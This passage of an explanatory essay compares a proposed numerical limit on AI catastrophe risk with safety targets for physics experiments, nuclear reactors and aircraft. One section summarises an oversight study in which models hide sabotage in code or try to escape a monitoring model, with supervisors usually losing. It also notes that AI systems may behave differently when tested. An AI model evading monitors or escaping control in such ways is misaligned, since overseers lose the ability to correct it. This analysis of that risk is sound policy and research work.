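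### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report usually includes only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound.

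Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the reported risk. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Only a more reliable argument, or some separate reason to think catastrophe is unlikely, would lower it much.

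A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The bomb's designers also made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

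The argument about strangelets and supernovae has around 30 steps. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, which had been running for five years. The case counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and bounded the risk at one in a trillion a year. The new bound was stronger than the old one, but that does not excuse the gap in the original argument.

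Physicists can make a case more robust by giving several independent arguments. Some people feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, they argued, it would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left similar black holes trapped inside the Earth and other bodies. In case both arguments were wrong, they also calculated that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

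Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). By the formula, such a number is almost no guide to the actual risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger. Ord and his colleagues accepted that the three layers made the case much stronger but still thought it needed more work. Suppose society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from the collider, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the whole argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster must then be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming that it was.

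Colliders and AI differ most in this last quantity, P(X|not A). Physicists would still have theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist even if somebody refuted the argument from cosmic rays. But if a developer's safety argument for an advanced AI were refuted, the estimated risk would return to what it was before the argument, which some people in the industry put at around 1% a year. At that level, the chance of a flaw in the argument would have to be below one in a million to bring the total risk below one in 100 million a year. Two arguments that each had one chance in a thousand of being flawed would come close, but only if they were entirely independent.

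Ord and his colleagues also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to cause such a disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. AI developers cannot rely on this reply, since many of them can describe how a powerful AI might escape control.

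### A Compton constant for AI

Twenty years after correcting the argument for RHIC, Tegmark asked AI companies for a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said they "have to calculate" the "Compton constant," the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that agreement among several companies' results would create the political will for international safety rules.

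The paper behind this call, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), is by Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied a plan in which people use a trusted AI to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

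To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had existing language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides sabotage in a computer program and a second model inspects the code. In another, a model playing a fictional company's AI tries to escape while a second monitors it, and a third narrates the story and decides who won. The other two games involve finding a hidden killer among villagers and judging a debate.

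The researchers rated the models on the scale used for chess players and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. They used these to calculate how often supervision would succeed if the final AI were 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. In chess, a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 11 games. With the best number of steps for each game, supervision would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10% with sabotaged code, 13.5% in the villagers' game and 51.7% in the debates. A debate judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

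Failure rates of about 90% in the escape and sabotage games match Tegmark's figure, but they are better read as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the risk. They depend on the 400-point gap, and a smaller gap would generally give a lower risk. The calculation also assumes that the steps in the chain are independent and that the lines continue beyond the models tested. Those lines are a kind of scaling law, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" that may fail outside the range of experience. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, so the games don't show how likely a real system is to try. Engels and colleagues call their games simplified, and say that the method would estimate the real probability of losing control if it were applied to more realistic settings.

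It is also a probability for one attempt at supervision, so it cannot be compared directly with a yearly target. If companies repeated the process with each new generation of AI, the overall chance of keeping control would shrink each time.

Nobody seems to have calculated Compton's original figure either, and the paper calls the story apocryphal. Buck reported the figure as three in a million. The paper gives three in 100,000, which is ten times as high, and The Guardian gives one in three million, which is a ninth of Buck's figure.

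### Whether the demand on AI is isolated

These cases weaken the charge that Russell's target holds AI to a strict standard that isn't applied to other technologies. When physicists thought an experiment might destroy humanity, they looked for reasons to rule out that outcome before going ahead, even during a war. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. Kent demanded a far stricter limit for colliders than Russell does for AI, and Tegmark was checking the safety arguments for RHIC long before he campaigned about superintelligence.

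But physicists never had to meet a numerical limit that an outside regulator had set in advance. If Compton had a limit, he set it himself. Brookhaven set none, and its reviewers declined to suggest one. Russell is therefore asking for a stricter procedure than any of these experiments followed, although Kent wanted something similar for physics.

AI's larger risk is a reason for the stricter procedure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decisions often have to rely on experts' rough probability estimates, and that their estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Bethe thought that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, and the Brookhaven reviewers thought the same of a disaster at RHIC. Neither project had senior insiders who, like some in AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and kept working.

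Physicists could also give an argument that their experiments were safe, which AI developers cannot yet do. They knew which reaction to fear and which laws governed it, and more extreme versions of their experiments had already occurred in nature. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe argued that nuclear reactions must be rarer in the material around an exploding atomic bomb than in the center of an ordinary star, because the material is much cooler. AI developers have no comparable evidence from nature about whether a planet would survive building a superintelligent AI. An AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a nitrogen nucleus.

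Without natural experiments, developers could still try assuming the worst about everything they cannot measure, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did. This worked in 1946 because the air would have lost energy faster than it gained it even if every collision had caused fusion. For AI, the worst case is that the system tries to escape and is much more capable than its supervisor. When Engels and his colleagues assumed this in their games, the supervisor usually lost.

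## Nuclear reactors

Russell took his number from nuclear power. Unlike the physicists at Trinity and Brookhaven, the builders of a nuclear plant need permission from an outside regulator. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has numerical safety targets. But plants had been supplying electricity for almost 29 years when the NRC adopted those targets in 1986, and it did not make meeting them a condition for a license.

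### Licenses without a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. In March 1957, nine months before the first full-scale US nuclear plant started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the AEC published an estimate of the damage that the worst reactor accident could do. Its report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat on a typical site. An accident there could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

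Nobody had calculated how likely this was. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that no one "knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), an article by the NRC's historian, traces the number to 1950, when a safety committee said that odds of one in a million would settle its worries about the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. General Electric, which ran those reactors, had too little operating experience to calculate the odds.

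Without waiting for the calculation, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957 and limited how much a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. Owners bought some private insurance, and the government covered the rest up to $500 million, as EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* explains. That was a fourteenth of the damage estimated in WASH-740. The limit helped attract private investors, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

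The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts today's cap at about $16.3 billion per accident, nearly all of which the owners of 95 reactors would share. Adjusted for inflation, WASH-740's $7 billion is roughly $80 billion. Congress renewed the arrangement in 2024 through the end of 2065, according to the American Nuclear Society. This history counts against Russell's hope that insurers would make AI companies safer, because Congress capped nuclear companies' liability when they faced a possible accident too large to insure.

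The AEC still examined each plant before licensing it. Its engineers imagined a set of accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and checked whether the plant could withstand them. They also required several layers of protection, so that radiation would escape only if every layer failed. Engineers call this defense in depth. Like the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, this method used worst-case assumptions in place of probabilities. But the physicists had concluded that ignition could not happen, whereas the AEC accepted some remaining risk without estimating its size.

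In 1964 Congress asked for an update to WASH-740, and the AEC tried to add the missing probability of a major accident. One contractor, with few operating data, could say only that such an accident would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. At that maximum rate, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, put the odds between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The staff thought both estimates useless. The worst case had grown to 45,000 deaths because reactors were larger. The AEC withheld the results until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

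Until 1966, engineers counted on a reactor's containment building to hold the radiation in any accident. Then the AEC's advisers realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was extremely improbable.

Companies estimated that accidents were extremely unlikely. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense," and experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The argument led the AEC's staff to write down an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident, and one in ten million for any single way it could happen. According to Wellock, nobody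 could verify such goals without generations of operating experience.

### Calculating a meltdown from its parts

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. About 60 people worked for three years, at a cost of $4 million, to produce the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975). American plants of the type it covered had run for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the risk was below 1.5% per reactor-year, so Rasmussen's team calculated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people.

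The team used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the water, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But the pumps share a power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing emergency cooling, through failure of both pumps or of the power, is therefore about 1/10,000 + 1/1,000, or 1.1 in 1,000. A third pump would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from the shared power supply.

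An event tree then works forward from the broken pipe. If such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, a break without emergency cooling will occur about 1.1 times in a million reactor-years. The estimate will be too low if the engineers have overlooked a cause.

Rasmussen's team did this for thousands of possible accidents and put the total chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, the chance of a melt at any of them would be one in 200 each year. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The estimated chance of an accident that killed 100 or more people soon afterwards was one in ten million per reactor-year, and for 1,000 or more it was one in 100 million.

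The 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000, which surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973, before doing much of the detailed work, he had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human errors and single faults that disabled several systems at once, all of which the older method had neglected.

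Critics objected that the summary compared these uncertain estimates with well-recorded risks such as plane crashes. A review group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but found their margins of error "greatly understated," according to a University of Victoria summary. The NRC disowned part of the study in early 1979. That March, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified weaknesses of this kind, and its reputation recovered, but one accident could not show whether its overall probability was right.

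### The 1986 goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission and the NRC's own investigators told the agency to explain what level of safety it wanted. The NRC's advisory committee on reactors proposed a limit of one large fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The committee doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that melts would be far rarer than that, given earthquakes, sabotage and complicated chains of failures. It therefore also proposed a limit on how often a melt would release radiation, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

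The NRC held two workshops, invited public comment and tested a draft for two years. Its final statement of August 1986 set two goals for the health of people near a plant. For people within a mile, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For those within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance translated these into yearly risks of about one in two million and one in 500,000 for an average person nearby.

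The final policy statement, issued in 1986, left out the limit on core melts. The NRC staff later said that the statement "was not a regulation". In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging their regulations. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. The commissioners added that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

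The NRC uses the numbers to decide whether its rules are strict enough and whether an improvement is worth ordering. If the estimated frequency for an existing plant is above one in 10,000, the NRC expects that any change the owner proposes will lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. It does not close the plant for missing the benchmark. When manufacturers adopted a goal of one in 100,000 for new designs, the commissioners welcomed it but refused to make it a requirement.

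The staff gave up on one numerical target in 1993 because they could not find a workable definition of the harm. The 1986 statement had suggested that a "large release" of radiation should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large," and found that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals. A law that limited the risk of an AI catastrophe would have to define "catastrophe," and could run into the same problem.

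Britain also published its limits decades after opening its first nuclear power station in 1956. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation now says the yearly chance that an accident at a site will kill any given person nearby should be below one in 10,000, and inspectors need not press for further reductions once it is below one in a million. For accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, the corresponding figures are one in 100,000 and one in ten million. British law also requires operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

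### The one in ten million figure

| Source of the figure | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark | Serious core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Manufacturers' goal for new American designs | Serious core damage, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| WASH-1400 estimate | Core melt, per reactor | 1 in 20,000 |
| Russell | Meltdown | 1 in 10 million |
| WASH-1400 estimate | Accident that soon kills 100 or more, per reactor | 1 in 10 million |
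| Britain, stricter figure | Accident that eventually kills 100 or more, per site | 1 in 10 million |
| World record to date | Core melt, per reactor | About 1 in 4,000 |

Russell's figure for a meltdown, one in ten million, is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. That figure does appear in official documents, but for accidents that kill at least 100 people.

Some manufacturers claim to do better than Russell's figure. General Electric and Hitachi calculated about one core-damage accident in 60 million reactor-years for their ESBWR design, and NuScale calculated about one in three billion for its small reactor, counting only accidents that begin inside the plant. Neither design has produced commercial power. Westinghouse's AP1000, which runs in China and the US state of Georgia, has a calculated frequency of about one in two million. When the calculated risk is this small,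 as with the collider estimates, the chance that the analysts missed something matters more than the number they calculated.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so if Fukushima counts once because the same tsunami disabled all three reactors. Counting partial melts in smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the rate.

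If the true rate were one in 10,000, there would be two accidents on average in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about a third, so the record is compatible with the NRC's benchmark. If the rate were one in ten million, the chance of at least one accident would be 0.2%. The reactors that people have lived beside did not meet Russell's figure, although old Soviet reactors are weak evidence about a new American one.

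This weakens his derivation more than his conclusion. If extinction should be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, and the accepted risk of a meltdown is one in 10,000 a year, the limit for extinction becomes one in 100,000 to one in a million a year. Some people in the AI industry have given estimates that imply a risk of 1% a year, which would still be 1,000 to 10,000 times too high. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately, so it would allow the world's roughly 440 reactors a combined chance of core damage of about 4% a year, whereas a limit on extinction has to cover all AI systems together.

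Nuclear operators also cannot show by experience alone that they meet the benchmark. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident, which shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year. Showing a rate of one in 10,000 this way would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or more than three centuries for 95 reactors, so the case that they meet the benchmark still depends on fault trees.

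### Whether safety rules stopped new plants

Many supporters of nuclear power say that regulation became a ban in practice. The numerical targets cannot have caused this, because nobody had to meet them to get a license. Supporters blame the NRC's other rules, which they say made plants too expensive to build.

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973. Orders then collapsed, and after 1978 they stopped for three decades. Utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including all those ordered between 1974 and 1978. After adjusting for inflation, plants finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per unit of capacity as those finished in the early 1970s. New safety rules contributed to the increase, especially rules introduced during construction that forced builders to redo finished work.

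But utilities had canceled dozens of orders before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand fell by more than half after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates added to the cost of any project that took ten years to build. Poor management also raised costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) attributed more than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in containment building costs.

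Other countries kept building reactors under their own safety regulators. France completed more than 50 in about 25 years, and South Korea's state-owned utility reported falling costs as it repeated similar designs. This suggests that a country can regulate reactor safety without ending construction, although the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation because both governments also supported the industry.

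Two later American projects failed or nearly failed even though they had licenses. In 2012 the NRC approved two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. The owners of the Summer reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Regulation was partly responsible, because a rule about aircraft crashes had required a stronger outer building, but the builders also started work with an unfinished design and struggled to make the parts correctly.

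Regulation thus helped to make American plants slow and expensive to build, but it did not set a condition that nobody could meet. Critics have a stronger case against duties that have no clear end. NRC rules require operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," so if a plant becomes cheaper to run, it can become reasonable for its operator to spend more on safety. A numerical target can set a point at which builders may stop adding safety measures. Under the 1983 trial version of the goals, once a plant met all the numerical objectives, officials were to stop looking for improvements that might be worth their cost.

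In May 2025 President Trump signed an order to reform the NRC, blaming the agency for being too averse to risk. According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorized since then had entered service. Trump told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest doses of radiation do some harm. The NRC had until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

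Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, instead of the scheduled 27. However, they had begun a year before the order, and a 2024 law had already directed the agency to speed up. It is too early to know whether faster licensing makes plants cheaper, because TerraPower does not expect to finish its reactor until about 2030.

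### Treating AI like a reactor

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned and urged AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), and argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning. This approach is called defense in depth, and the AEC required it before it could calculate the probability of an accident. An AI company could also adopt it without having to meet a numerical target.

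Later that month, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* offered the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model. He argued that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another because one company's recklessness puts pressure on the rest to follow. American nuclear operators reached a similar conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody, and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute worked alongside a government regulator that could shut plants down.

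Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), want governments to set risk thresholds for AI as they did for nuclear power. They argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts should decide how much risk is acceptable, and that AI companies have taken over this decision. The NRC's workshops and public comments support their account of how the nuclear thresholds arose, but the figures they cite as an example support it less well. Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the utilities' research institute, proposed those figures and wanted to rely heavily on owners' financial interest in protecting their plants. The NRC did not adopt them.

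In practice, a "reactor-grade" standard has meant a target that regulators set after decades of operation, that engineers show they meet by modeling, and that a plant can miss without losing its license. Russell wants a much smaller number, set before the technology is in use, and wants developers refused permission if they cannot show they meet it. The critics are right that reactors never had to meet such a target before they came into use. But a reactor's builder always needed a license before starting it up, and had to explain to the government how the plant would survive the accidents that engineers could foresee. Reactors in 1957 were already more regulated than most AI companies have been.

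Society could also survive a reactor accident. WASH-740's worst case was thousands of deaths. Chernobyl cost the Soviet Union more than three times what it had gained from all its other nuclear plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, but engineers could still learn from the accident.

Developers have begun to borrow the nuclear industry's method as well as its standards. Ziosi and colleagues point to two proposals for managing AI risk that adapt techniques from nuclear power and aviation. A fault tree for an AI system would need failure rates, which developers lack, and would also have to cover people who misuse the system and a system that works against its operators. The nearest equivalent at a nuclear plant is sabotage, which the NRC left out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

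## Aircraft

Critics say that people flew before aviation met any numerical safety target, and this is true of its first six decades. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and for more than 20 years anyone in the United States could build an airplane and sell rides in it without a federal license. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required pilots to hold licenses and aircraft to pass an airworthiness inspection, but it set no maximum probability of a crash. Regulators first set one in the 1960s, for automatic landing.

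In the meantime the industry learned from its crashes. American airlines had 51 in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, or one every 10,000 hours at 100 miles an hour. Engineers were still discovering new causes of crashes in the 1950s. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as repeated flights would, until the metal tore. If a regulator had asked in 1952 how likely a Comet was to crash, the estimate would probably have left out this kind of metal fatigue.

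### Automatic landing

British airlines wanted to land in fog, when pilots cannot see the runway. The Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. It set this limit before any airline used automatic landing on passenger flights.

Trial landings could not show that the risk of an accident was as low as one in ten million per landing. By December 1962 a government research unit had made more than 10,000 safe landings with its system, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament. By the rule of three, those landings showed only that the risk was below about one in 3,300. Showing that it was below one in ten million would have taken 30 million landings without an accident.

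Manufacturers relied on redundancy instead. Elliott Brothers, which made the equipment for the Vickers VC10 airliner, used two separate, monitored autopilots, so that one fault was unlikely to disable both. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours on average, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 36 seconds before touchdown, which is a hundredth of an hour. Each autopilot then has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in that time. If the two fail independently, the chance that both do is one in ten billion. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours within months and use it to calculate the chance of an event too rare to observe.

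The government also planned to gain experience where a mistake would matter less. Airlines would begin using automatic landing in 1967, when visibility was good enough for pilots to see the runway, and would attempt blind landings with passengers by 1969, according to Hansard (1964). British European Airways made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight in 1965, two years ahead of the plan, according to Airways.

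This is a precedent for Russell, because an outside regulator set a number before passengers relied on the technology, and manufacturers found a way to show they met it. But the equipment did one task for a short time, and engineers understood its parts. If it was not ready, pilots could still land by hand or divert to another airport. The board was also reluctant to write fixed rules for such a new operation, so as late as 1968 it kept its requirements in technical notes and working drafts.

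### Where one in a billion comes from

At the same time, Britain and France were developing the supersonic airliner Concorde, and its British regulators wanted a limit that covered all of an aircraft's systems. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how they arrived at one.

They estimated that airliners of the time had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of these accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, such as the controls, hydraulics and electrical power. A new airliner's systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

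To check that total directly, engineers would have had to analyze every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an airliner has no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the risk. A failure condition is a dangerous state, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that one or more faults can bring about. The limit for each is then:

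1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Every number in this calculation is a round estimate. An airliner with 1,000 such failure conditions could meet the limit on each one and still suffer a severe accident every million hours from system failures alone, which was the rate from all causes in the 1960s. Unlike Russell's calculation, though, this one starts from a record of accidents.

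The FAA adopted the British figure in its *System Design Analysis* (1982). American rules already required the worst failures to be "extremely improbable," which the FAA now interpreted as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The current edition has four limits, which are stricter for failures with worse effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
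| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

One in a billion per hour is far laxer than Russell's one in 100 million per year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, Russell's limit is about one in 880 billion per hour, almost 900 times stricter than the aviation limit for one failure condition and almost 90,000 times stricter than the limit for all 100 together. The aviation limit, like the reactor benchmark, also applies to each machine separately.

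*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If one failure condition just meets the limit, there is about a 10% chance that it will occur somewhere in the fleet. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures. The FAA does not treat its figures as accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because airliners' safety in service remains acceptable.

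### How a manufacturer shows that it complies

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, before airlines can carry passengers in a new airliner. Its engineers list each system's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. The severity of those effects determines which limit applies.

They then assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is. If that failure alone could destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer has to change the design, usually by adding a backup. With rare exceptions, this applies even if the calculated chance of the failure is one in a trillion.

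Engineers do calculate probabilities for combinations of failures. They examine how each part can fail and draw fault trees like those used for reactors. In 1982 the FAA referred manufacturers to the NRC's handbook on fault trees. Engineers take failure rates from service records or, for electronics without such records, from a military handbook.

Hidden failures complicate the calculation, because a backup can break without anyone noticing until the main system fails too. Suppose a backup valve fails once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is at most about one in 1,000. If the main valve also fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is about one in a billion per hour. If mechanics checked the backup only every 10,000 hours, the risk would be ten times too high. The inspection schedule can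 therefore become a condition of the aircraft's certificate.

The result is wrong if the two failures share a cause, as with the reactor pumps that ran on the same power supply. In 1982 the FAA reported that mishandling such failures was the most common problem in the calculations it received.

The FAA also applies the limit with some flexibility. It may accept a result up to three times the limit, because failure rates are imprecise, and it lets manufacturers propose other methods. But a result below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

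When nobody can calculate the probability of a risk, the FAA still lets aircraft fly, relying on other evidence of safety or on an assumption. It exempts emergency exits and evacuation equipment from the probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so manufacturers may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warnings are clear and the workload is reasonable. The guidance leaves sabotage out of the external events that engineers must consider.

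### Software

Software is the most important part of an aircraft without a numerical safety target. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a program fails because somebody made a mistake when specifying or writing it. In 1982 the FAA said that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate the probability of such mistakes. It told manufacturers to follow DO-178, an industry standard for developing aircraft software.

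The standard specifies how carefully engineers must work. Its current edition has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At the higher levels, engineers must trace the code to written requirements, and people other than the programmers must check much of the work. For example, a program might apply the brakes only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At level A, tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This kind of testing is very expensive, and some researchers have complained that nobody has established how much it helps.

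The 1985 edition gave no probabilities because it concluded that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed," as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a nearly identical statement from the current edition.

Regulators nevertheless let software take over functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers process the pilot's commands before they reach most of the surfaces that steer the plane. This supports Russell's critics, because the part of an airliner that most resembles AI never had to meet the numerical limit. But AI developers could not comply with the substitute either, because engineers cannot trace the numbers inside a large language model to written requirements.

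### Why testing cannot supply the number

By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours of running without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly that long, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries. If engineers changed the software during that time, they would have to consider whether the earlier hours still counted.

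In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the same problem. They considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

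Correcting mistakes as they appear helps less than one might expect, because the mistakes that cause frequent failures appear first. Butler and Finelli took the records of six programs and assumed each would keep improving at the same pace. At that pace, engineers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program, to find the last mistake they had to remove. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

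Another idea is to copy the redundancy that works for hardware. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

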